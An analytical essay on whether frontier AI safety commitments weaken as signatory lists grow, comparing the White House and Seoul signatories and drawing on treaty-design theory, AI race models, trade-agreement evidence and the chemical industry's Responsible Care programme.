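# Do longer signatory lists weaken frontier AI safety commitments?

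## Who signed which commitments, and when

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to take certain precautions with its AI models, although no law requires it to. Two sets of these commitments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. In July 2023, US President Joe Biden's administration announced eight commitments that seven American companies had accepted (the White House commitments). In May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East had accepted (the Seoul commitments).

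The growth from seven signatories to sixteen raises an old concern from the study of treaties, that agreements with more members must settle for shallower cooperation. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) describes this view as common among scholars, but its model shows that the trade-off need not arise for a broad class of problems. If the trade-off does hold for AI companies, each additional signatory weakens what the earlier ones promise. Finding out requires defining "shallower" and establishing who signed what, which is more complicated than the two totals suggest.

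### Promises without penalties

The White House commitments began with seven companies, which Biden received at the White House on 21 July 2023: Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. He and Vice President Kamala Harris had convened the chief executives of the first four in May. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* sorts the seven into four established technology giants and three AI labs. The commitments range from testing models before release to marking AI-generated images. The administration had consulted twenty governments, according to the fact sheet reproduced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents. OpenAI's announcement, *Moving AI governance forward*, credits the White House with coordinating the process.

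The commitments set no penalty for a company that breaks them. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* described them at the time as unenforceable and not new regulation. Some of the commitments call for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that no one had created a mechanism to monitor implementation. They point out that under such an arrangement a company can decline to sign, sign and change nothing, implement the commitments only partly, or implement them in ways outsiders cannot verify. They also see advantages in voluntary commitments,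 which let companies try different approaches and keep one practice across countries with different legal systems.

The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. Wang and colleagues note that its later rescission did not undo what the companies had promised.

On 12 September 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients convened eight more companies for a second round of commitments. The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" while it was still preparing the executive order. Apple signed alone ten months later, after launching Apple Intelligence, its generative AI product. The White House announced this in one sentence of *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional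 Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), a fact sheet of 26 July 2024 that mostly reports what federal agencies had done under the order.

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, between the first two White House rounds and Seoul. The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, and its two host governments announced the new commitments that day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presents them as building on the Bletchley agreements and on earlier pledges, including the American ones. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary and contains no penalty. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements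 "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the deal in the UK government's press release and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

### What breadth and depth mean

Breadth means how many firms are on a signatory list and how varied they are. The two can change separately. For example, adding five more Californian software companies would make a list longer but hardly more varied.

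Depth is harder to measure. The usual definition comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, who defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Applied to companies, depth is how far a commitment makes a signatory depart from what it would have done anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from conditions on the day of signing or by projecting forward the rate of change in the years before. They admitted that both methods are crude.

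By this definition, the same text can be deep for one signatory and shallow for another. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework setting out which severe risks a company tests for, what levels of risk are too high, and what it will do if a risk reaches those levels. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before, as its vice president Anna Makanju mentioned in the UK government's announcement. The promise therefore largely described what OpenAI already did, whereas a company with no framework had to write one. So adding signatories without changing the text could, in principle, bring in the companies that have to do the most to comply.

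Depth also has to be split between the page and the world. Downs and colleagues separated the change that a treaty requires from the change that it achieves. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade regime, draws a similar line between depth read from written agreements and depth estimated from what members do. For the AI commitments the pair is:

- **Depth on paper**: what the text asks for, meaning its scope, precision, deadlines and checks.
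- **Depth in practice**: what signatories can be shown to have done because of the commitment.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, treat specific obligations, monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement as separate dimensions of depth on paper. A text can gain on one while losing on another. Depth in practice is difficult to establish because studies usually measure only what companies did, not whether they did it because of the commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed anything they would not have changed otherwise. The White House commitments did not require such a report.

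High compliance doesn't show that a commitment is strong, because a signatory that keeps all its promises may have promised little. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined school board member who favours budget cuts. She counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by three quarters. The counts are about equal, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music.

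As a list of signatories grows, two different changes can look the same in the group's average. One is a composition effect, in which the average falls because newcomers do less, with no change among earlier members. Suppose, with invented figures, that seven companies each carry out 90 percent of a set of promises, and nine more then sign the same text and carry out 50 percent each. The group's average drops to 67.5 percent, though the first seven do exactly what they did before.

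Weakened terms are a separate effect, in which the text requires less because more firms had to accept it. The softer text then applies to the first seven signatories too. Average compliance can even rise, because easier promises are easier to keep. A softer text alone doesn't show that adding signatories weakened the terms, since drafters may also soften a text because a government has changed its mind or because the first version was technically clumsy. Showing that requires a difference between two texts and some reason to think that the added signatories caused it.

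### Two lists, not one

The table gives every addition to either list up to February 2025.

| Date | List | Companies added | Total on that list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 7 |
| 12 September 2023 | White House | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 15 |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | 16 |
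| 26 July 2024 | White House | Apple | 16 |
| 7 February 2025 | Seoul | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | 20 |

The last row combines two sources. The change log in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, but does not name or count them. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named four that day, which brings the total to twenty with the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, independently includes 01.ai and MiniMax among the companies that have agreed to the commitments. In June 2026 the UK government's page still showed no later additions.

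"Seven to sixteen" therefore compares the first signatory counts of two separate documents, the White House and Seoul commitments, which had different sponsors and texts. The White House list grew from seven to fifteen to sixteen, and the Seoul list grew from sixteen to twenty. On the day the Seoul commitments were announced, the White House list already had fifteen names, one fewer than the Seoul list. The UK government may have encouraged people to treat them as one list when it described Seoul as building on the Bletchley agreements with an "expanded list of signatories".

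The White House and Seoul lists differ much more in membership than in length. All seven of the first White House signatories also signed at Seoul in May 2024, as did Cohere and IBM from the second round, so nine companies were on both lists. The other seven Seoul signatories had not signed the White House commitments: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Six companies from the second White House round did not sign at Seoul: Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Nvidia joined the Seoul list in February 2025, which raised the overlap to ten. By then, twenty-six different companies, including Apple, had signed at least one of the two sets of commitments.

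The first seven companies all accepted both the July 2023 text and the May 2024 text. This helps in testing whether the terms weakened, because a difference between the texts cannot be due to any of those companies leaving. It could still be due to the companies that joined them, the change of host, or what everyone had learned in the ten months between.

### Different countries, different trades

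The White House signatories were mostly American, including all of the first seven. The White House later described the first fifteen as "leading U.S. AI companies", though at least one, Cohere, is Canadian. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories in the United States, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada, France and China. Of the seven Seoul signatories that had not signed the White House commitments, only xAI is American.

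Four companies joined the Seoul list in February 2025, making it a quarter longer without adding a country. Nvidia and Magic are American, and MiniMax and 01.ai are Chinese. Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory, and MLex called the rise to three a significant increase. Nationality has some practical weight because the Seoul text gives the government of the country where a company is headquartered a possible role in advising on risk thresholds. The sixteen original signatories were headquartered in six countries.

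A broad list of signatories can still omit major developers. The UK government claimed that its sixteen companies represented the most significant AI companies in the world, but it was describing a group it had convened itself. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose free app had caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price weeks before the February update, is on neither list.

The White House list also became more varied by line of business. The first seven companies all developed general-purpose models. The second round added three more developers (Cohere, IBM and Stability AI), along with Nvidia, which designs chips, Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which mainly sell software applications. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the document for that round, refers to companies' different responsibilities according to their roles in developing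 AI. Wang and colleagues object that the same promises applied to all the companies, even though some promises made little sense for some companies. Their example is tighter security around model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, for firms that largely do not develop models. By their count, only eight of the eventual sixteen signatories developed models that produce audio or images.

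Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for companies at the leading edge, gives a rough second measure. Wang and colleagues report that it had six members at the end of 2024, all from the first White House round. Inflection was the only one of the original seven signatories that was not a member, and none of the nine later White House signatories belonged.

Most of the new signatories at Seoul build their own models, including Mistral AI, xAI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, whose chief executive described it in the UK government's press release as committed to open-sourcing its large language models. Samsung is the clearest exception, and MLex grouped Nvidia with it as a hardware company when Nvidia joined. The data supplier and the three application companies from the second White House round never signed the Seoul commitments. The White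 House list therefore expanded mainly to other types of business and the Seoul list mainly to other countries, which may put different pressures on a text. A chip designer may have no models for a commitment to cover, while a model developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi has many and would consult a different government about them.

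## Formal models: when a larger group agrees on less, and when it does not

### One policy for every member

The usual argument for keeping a group small depends on how its members agree on terms. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) modelled an organisation whose members vote on a single policy that applies to all of them. Each member has a preferred level of policy. If the members are ranked from most to least cooperative, majority voting selects the level preferred by the median member, the one in the middle. A stricter proposal fails because the median member and everyone less cooperative vote against it, and together they form a majority. A laxer proposal likewise fails because the median member and everyone more cooperative oppose it.

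Gilligan illustrates this with eleven states that pump pollution into a shared body of water. State 1 wants to pollute least and state 11 most. If all eleven join, the group adopts the preference of the median member, state 6. If only states 1 to 5 join, it adopts state 3's. Adding states that want to pollute more shifts the median and leaves the founders with a weaker agreement.

A laxer rule can still produce deeper cuts, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that without an agreement state 1 would emit one unit, state 2 two units, and so on up to state 11, for a total of 66, and that each group's adopted policy is a ceiling on each member's emissions. The five-member group's ceiling of three units forces state 4 to cut one unit and state 5 to cut two, so the total falls to 63. The eleven-member group's ceiling of six units forces states 7 to 11 to cut between one and five units each,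 so the total falls to 51. The larger group achieves five times the reduction with a laxer rule. The average cut per member is also larger, although states 4 and 5 no longer have to cut anything.

Downs and colleagues recommended that a group start small, with the most cooperative members, and admit the others in order of their preferences. Gilligan adds that, on this advice, laxer states get in only as they become more willing to accept a strict policy. The voting rule can also protect the founders' policy. Gilligan's illustration uses simple majorities, but Downs and colleagues assumed that a decision requires two-thirds of the members. If the first five states settle on state 3's level and then admit states 6, 7 and 8, five of the eight members will want a looser rule, which is short of two-thirds. They will have enough votes only when state 9 joins.

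Even in the small group, the single policy permits states 1 and 2 to pollute more than before, because without a treaty they would have polluted less than state 3's level. The assumption about voting also fits treaties poorly, as Gilligan points out, because a state that loses the vote can refuse to sign, or can sign and cheat. Companies can do the same with voluntary commitments.

The trade-off doesn't depend on voting. Gilligan describes another model, by London, Slantchev and Stone, in which nobody votes and a dominant state asks every member to contribute the same percentage of its national product to a shared good. Small states won't pay as large a percentage as big ones, so the dominant state has to lower the percentage for everyone or leave some small states out.

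Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the incentives a founder must offer members to join. If the founder offers everyone the same deal, it has to satisfy the member for whom compliance is most burdensome, and all the others receive more than they needed. Tailored deals avoid that waste but require much more negotiation, since 100 countries form 4,950 pairs. The founder may therefore offer one uniform deal to the members who need the smallest incentives, add separate deals for those who need more, and exclude those who need the most. Thompson and Verdier expect the uniform part to be shallow. Their account also suggests that drafters so often settle for a common text anyway because it saves them from negotiating with each party separately.

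### Different levels for different members

These models share what Gilligan calls the identical-policy assumption, and he argues that the trade-off disappears without it. For example, suppose two states want clean water and a third hardly cares. The third won't sign a treaty that makes it cut pollution deeply. Letting the first two pollute more won't persuade it, because it gains nothing from their pollution. It wants a high limit for itself. A treaty with two low limits and one high one can leave all three better off, provided the high limit is still below what the third state would otherwise emit.

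He uses a formal model to work out how strict those limits would be. Each state prefers a certain level of pollution for itself and zero for every other state. Its loss is the square of the gap between its actual and preferred levels, plus the squares of the other states' levels. Because the levels are squared, a cut by a heavy polluter helps the other states more than an equal cut by a light one.

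The states then bargain. A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that names the states it invites and sets a level for each. If all of them accept, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and a proposer is again chosen at random. Once a treaty is running, members punish a state that cheats by going back to their preferred levels for a set number of periods. The proposer wants the best deal for itself, so it gives each invited state just enough to make it sign or to keep it from cheating, whichever takes more.

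In Gilligan's five-state example, lower numbers mean more restraint. Four states prefer a level of 1, and state 5, the least cooperative, prefers a level of 2. State 1 proposes the treaty. The table compares a treaty among all five states with one that leaves out state 5. The values in the no-treaty column follow from the preferred levels.

| | No treaty | State 5 left out | All five in |
|---|---|---|---|
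| State 1 (proposer) | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

With state 5 in the treaty, the ordinary members accept a limit of 0.11 instead of 0.333 because state 5 cuts its own level from 2 to 1.34. The harm it does to each of the others is the square of its level, so that harm falls from 4 to about 1.8. The ordinary members then gain more from the treaty than they need in order to sign it, which lets the proposer ask more of them. The proposer could relax its own limit instead, but that would change only one state's level, while tightening the ordinary members' limits changes three. Each ordinary member also benefits from the cuts made by the other two, so the proposer can ask for still deeper cuts.

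Even here, the proposer does less in the broader treaty, relaxing its own limit slightly from 0.465 to 0.514. The combined pollution of states 1 to 4 still falls from 1.465 to about 0.84. Gilligan's proof that members never do less in a larger treaty covers only the states that don't propose, and he expects the proposer's pollution usually to rise.

Gilligan also restores the identical-policy assumption in his own model. The single level is then a weighted average of all the members' preferred levels, so a reluctant newcomer raises it for everyone. In some cases no single level is acceptable to the whole group, and the states that prefer the highest levels have to stay out.

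How far this applies to AI companies depends on who chooses the differing levels. In Gilligan's model, states bargain over the levels and write them into the treaty, so each limit is part of a trade. Self-set terms, such as a promise that each company will publish risk thresholds of its own choosing, involve no such trade. The texts of the AI commitments determine which clauses are self-set. A state in the model that chose its level alone would choose the one it prefers, as it does without a treaty. Self-set terms therefore also avoid the trade-off, because a company that picks its own level needn't lower it when others join, but it also needn't raise it above what it would have done anyway. The pressure to raise it would have to come from something outside the model, such as public embarrassment over a lax threshold.

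Gilligan admits another limit of his model. State 5 would be better off outside the treaty if the other four went ahead without it, with a loss of 0.549 instead of 0.739. It signs only because the model's rules require unanimity, so if it refused, no state would restrain itself and bargaining would continue. As Gilligan says, real treaties don't wait for every relevant state to ratify. The AI commitments didn't wait for every relevant company either, so a company could decline to sign and the others could still go ahead.

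### The size of a stable group

Without the unanimity rule, states can free ride, gaining from others' restraint without restraining themselves. The economist Scott Barrett models this problem in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, each country decides whether to join a treaty, and the members then choose what is best for them as a group. No third party can enforce agreements between countries, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) explains this in less technical terms.

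In the simplest version there are N actors. An actor that restrains itself loses c and gives a benefit b to every actor, including itself. No actor gains by restraining itself alone, because c is greater than b, but all of them gain if they all do it, because c is less than Nb. The stable group has k members, where k is the smallest whole number for which kb is at least c.

In an example with sixteen actors, each member of the agreement bears a cost of 5 and gives every actor, member or not, a benefit of 2. Two members would each receive 4, which is less than the cost, so they would not cooperate. Three members each receive 6, for a net gain of 1. If one left, the other two would stop cooperating and the leaver's gain would fall to 0, so all three stay. A fourth member would raise each member's net gain to 3, but any of the four could then leave and receive 6 at no cost, because the other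 three would continue. The group therefore settles at three members, and the sixteen actors gain 81 in total. Full cooperation would give them 27 each, or 432 in total.

If the benefit falls to 0.35 and the cost stays at 5, fourteen members receive 4.9 each, which doesn't cover the cost, and fifteen receive 5.25, which does, so the stable group has fifteen members. Like the group of three, it holds together because the rest would give up if one member left. Yet cooperation among all sixteen would be worth only 0.6 to each. Large stable groups form where there is little to gain from cooperating or, in Barrett's blunter version, where nobody really needs a global agreement.

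Every member bears a cost of 5 in both examples, so the members of the large group do exactly as much as the members of the small one. The groups differ in how much good their restraint does. This is slightly different from the idea that broad agreements are shallow, which the result is often taken to support. A softer text also doesn't attract more members in this model. If each member has to do half as much, so that the cost falls to 2.5 and the benefit from 2 to 1, the stable group still has three members.

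The exception is a promise so mild that an actor would keep it out of self-interest, because it gains at least as much from its own restraint as it gives up. Nobody then has a reason to stay out, so the list can be any length. If a text with many signatories is undemanding, the later signatories therefore need not have weakened it. It may have been undemanding from the start, and that may be why so many signed.

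Barrett separates joining from complying. In the second half of the 1998 paper, he assumes that every signatory keeps its word, and in the version above the stable group is no larger than when members have to police one another. If that is right, better monitoring of signatories would do little to get others to sign. It would still matter for the AI commitments, since nobody can assume that every company keeps its word.

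Barrett also warns against applying the model to companies. Firms can often write a contract and have a court enforce it, so their agreements need not be self-enforcing. Where the law forbids them to cooperate, they may be unable to negotiate openly. The White House and Seoul commitments look more like the treaties he models than like contracts, because neither carries a penalty. But a government convened the companies in each case, and a government can legislate if the promises fail, whereas states have no such authority above them. A company might sign to avoid legislation, and Barrett's payoffs don't include this motive.

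### Races in which outsiders matter more

In Barrett's model, an outsider contributes nothing but also takes nothing from the members. Competition between AI developers can be harsher, because a developer that slows down to run safety tests may lose customers or a technical lead to one that doesn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. In each round, each developer either follows safety precautions or skips them. Precautions take time and money, so a developer that skips them moves faster and wins the whole prize if its rival follows them. If the two finish together, they share the prize. A developer that skips precautions also risks a disaster in which it loses everything.

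Suppose that carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, and that the race is short enough for the final prize to outweigh everything earned on the way. Under their formulas, if the probability of disaster is below one third, the speed is worth the danger even for the two developers jointly. Above about 78 percent, caution prevails without intervention. Between these values, both would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because developers copy whatever has worked for others.

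Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to be safe before the race begins. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. Either the rival or an outside institution penalizes a developer that breaks the pledge by slowing it down. A developer that never pledged faces no penalty. In their simulations, this arrangement made unsafe conduct rarer in the middle range without discouraging risk-taking where the danger was low. But it needed effective penalties. When the rival imposed the penalty and lost as much speed as the offender, some developers pledged and then cheated.

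In the lower part of that middle range, the most successful strategy was to pledge, stay safe with a partner who had also pledged, and punish a partner who cheated. Its users dropped their precautions against a developer that hadn't pledged. A company's safety therefore depends on who else has signed, and leaving a rival out makes members less careful. Some AI companies have attached conditions about competitors to their own policies. The strategy's conditional behaviour may matter less than it appears, because overall safety was similar when Han and colleagues had these players stay safe whether or not their partner had pledged.

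The model has only two developers in the race, so it doesn't show what happens when a list grows from seven names to sixteen. Han and colleagues leave pledges among larger groups to future work. The pledges in the model also come with penalties. The AI commitments have none, which makes them closer to the case in which some signatories cheat.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the race to three labs, each of which decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three, and each lab counts only its own part of that loss. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They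 take 69 months under a common rule that sets the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. A pledge's effect also depends on what it covers. In the calibration, making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the common rule on research speed reduces it to 4.1 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six firms signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the labs race as fast as before.

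These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. If the starting probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, competition for the prize accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule. The direction of the result seems more useful than its size. Gan also finds that each lab is more inclined to race when there are more labs, but this result concerns the number of labs that exist, not the number that sign. A lab that signs was usually in the race already, and its signature changes only whether the rule covers it.

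High stakes can also produce restraint without any agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms can keep racing but can't sustain joint restraint. If it is high, they hold back, and in an intermediate range either pattern can persist. A joint announcement might help firms settle on restraint in that range, although the model doesn't include agreements.

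This looks like the opposite of Barrett's result, in which cooperation is hardest where it would help most. The results differ because of what an actor gains from its own restraint. In Barrett's game, that gain is always smaller than what the actor gives up. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leading firm alone determines how far capabilities run ahead of safety, so a large enough risk gives it a reason to pause even while the other firm races to catch up. A promise to pause would then have little depth, since the leader would have paused anyway. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This makes disclosure terms more valuable than they may look.

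If AI development resembles these races, counting signatories is a poor way to judge a list. Adding nine companies that sell application software would barely change the members' position, while adding one fast developer could let every member accept stricter promises. The worry that longer lists weaken commitments would then apply mainly to newcomers who have a say in the shared text but are not in the race.

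### What each model implies

In the table, a strong outsider is a capable actor that hasn't signed. Entries for self-set terms assume that each signatory picks its own level without bargaining. In several rows, this means working out what the model's actors would do if left alone.

| Model | Common terms | Self-set terms | A strong outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downs and colleagues: members vote | Weaken if less cooperative members join at the outset; a small start helps | Each member keeps its preferred level, whoever else joins | Keeping it out preserves strict terms but leaves its conduct unchanged |
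| Gilligan: members bargain | Weaken, because one level has to suit everyone | No depth; levels that differ through bargaining become stricter for ordinary members as the group grows | Ordinary members restrain themselves less, and total pollution rises |
| Barrett: actors may free ride | The group stays small unless little is at stake | Nobody restrains itself | It earns more than the members do, but doesn't raise their costs |
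| Han and colleagues: two developers race | Both stay safe if both pledge and breaking the pledge brings an effective penalty | Carelessness spreads at middling levels of risk | Conditional signatories drop their precautions |
| Gan: three labs race | A rule on research speed greatly reduces risk if it binds every lab | Each lab picks its racing speed | It slows only part of the way, so the members' restraint achieves less |
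| Fudenberg and Koh: two firms, no agreement | Outside the model | Firms race at low risk and hold back at high risk | A firm that is behind races to catch up, but the leader may still pause |

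## The record of treaties and industry programmes

The formal models don't establish how often larger groups agree to weaker commitments in practice, so researchers have looked for evidence in treaties and voluntary programmes for companies. Compliance rates are the easiest figures to collect but the least useful for measuring depth.

### Why good compliance can mislead

By the early 1990s, several political scientists and legal scholars were arguing that states generally keep their treaties with little threat of punishment. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, weak administration or economic change, and recommended consultation and technical help over sanctions. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high, but attributed it to the kinds of treaties states choose to make, most of which require only small departures from existing plans. A state gains little by cheating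 on such a treaty, so enforcement hardly matters.

Downs and colleagues took some of their examples from arms control. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Americans were building none at the time, and the Soviets could finish those they had started. A later agreement, SALT II, reduced launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also questioned the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified the protocol, and Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that it formalised reductions polluters were already prepared to make.

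Companies can still comply with demanding rules if breaking them is expensive. For more than two decades, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil at sea as an international agreement allowed. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The tanks were costly and reduced cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect.

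One of their cases, the Mediterranean Plan, comes close to being an example of weakened terms. Its member countries reached consensus by abandoning any meaningful restriction on dumping waste at sea, and pollution then increased. But Downs and colleagues don't compare the plan with a stricter text that a smaller group had accepted, so the case can't show that the number of countries weakened the terms. They also said they didn't know whether regimes with many members have to be shallow. Their cases illustrate an argument and are not a representative sample, and each depends on a judgement about what states would have done anyway.

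### Trade agreements

That judgement is easier to make in trade, because economists have a standard way of estimating how much two countries would trade without an agreement. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* applies this method to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. The paper measures depth as the extra trade between two countries when both are members. Its main sample has 681,086 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in one year between 1948 and 2012.

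GATT had ten effective members in 1948. Joint membership then raised imports by about a fifth, more than twice its average effect over the whole period. By about 1964, when GATT had around 60 members, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO began with 98 effective members and a clear effect on trade, which also faded as membership approached 148 in about 2005.

Negotiating rounds added obligations, and countries that joined later tended to face stricter entry terms, so the commitments grew deeper on paper while becoming shallower in practice. The proposed explanation is that both organisations decided by consensus, so any member could block a new rule. Governments that had given up tariffs could therefore protect their industries by other means that the members never agreed to ban. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against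 it.

The WTO complicates this account because it started with almost ten times as many members as GATT had in 1948, yet had a larger average effect on trade. The study attributes the deeper agreement to pressure from the United States and the European Community, which forced an end to the final round of GATT negotiations. A large group can apparently accept more demanding terms when its most powerful members insist on them.

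The result for GATT also depends on the statistical method. A stricter method, which keeps pairs of countries that didn't trade at all, finds no effect of GATT at any membership size, and so no decline, though the WTO's effect still declines. A more basic problem is that membership grew in most years, so the effect of adding members is hard to separate from anything else that made membership less valuable over time. The study controls for changes in each country's overall trade, but not for changes in what membership was worth. Its estimate is also an average across all pairs of members, so it could have fallen because newcomers gained little from joining, even if existing members gained as much as before.

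Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, examined 234 trade agreements that give members better terms than outsiders. They found a trade-off between breadth and depth in initial agreements among several states, where larger groups tend to have more varied preferences. They did not find it in follow-up agreements, which they attribute to what members learned from the first. Nor did they find it when a regional bloc negotiated with an outsider, because the bloc's institutions narrow its members' differences and the talks then resemble those between two countries. The result for follow-up agreements may partly reflect selection. States unhappy with a first agreement are less likely to negotiate a second, so the groups that return may be those that found it easiest to agree.

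### Environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They measured depth by recording whether each text contained certain provisions, then estimated how each provision affected ratification while holding the others constant.

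| Provision in the treaty | Estimated effect on the number of ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Technical or financial help for all members | 79% more |
| Technical or financial help for developing countries | 648% more |
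| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Targets discouraged countries from joining, but monitoring and enforcement provisions apparently didn't. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments needn't always weaken a treaty to gain members, and that offering help may work better. This is encouraging, but their measure records only whether each provision is present, so a token inspection clause scores the same as a strict one. They acknowledge that countries may have ignored the monitoring and enforcement provisions because most were weak.

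Whether the Montreal Protocol counts as deep depends on the measure. In this dataset it looks both deep and broad, because it has targets, monitoring and enforcement, and 164 countries had ratified it. Downs and colleagues considered it shallow because the cuts were already under way. Both descriptions can be true, since the dataset records depth on paper and Downs and colleagues were judging depth in practice.

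The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also counts as having specific targets, and 109 countries had ratified it, while the statistical model predicted 64. But its targets applied only to a listed group of countries. The others could ratify without accepting a limit on their emissions, so the long list of members doesn't show that so many countries would accept a demanding target. Kyoto is an example of a treaty that sets strict terms for only some of its members, as Gilligan's model allows.

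A larger gap is that Bernauer and colleagues could observe only finished texts. Negotiators who wanted many members may have softened the targets before anyone ratified. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this and say it probably leads them to underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries. Their findings therefore concern who accepts a finished text, not whether the hope of a long signatory list weakened it beforehand. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* reports that the few studies comparing agreements at their founding found little sign that larger groups wrote shallower agreements, and that in one set of agreements larger groups wrote deeper ones.

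### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Programmes that companies join resemble the AI commitments more closely than treaties do, and researchers have studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care closely. The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

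Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies largely set their own terms. They had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each company decided by how much. They assessed their own progress every year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association, but no outside check was required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so.

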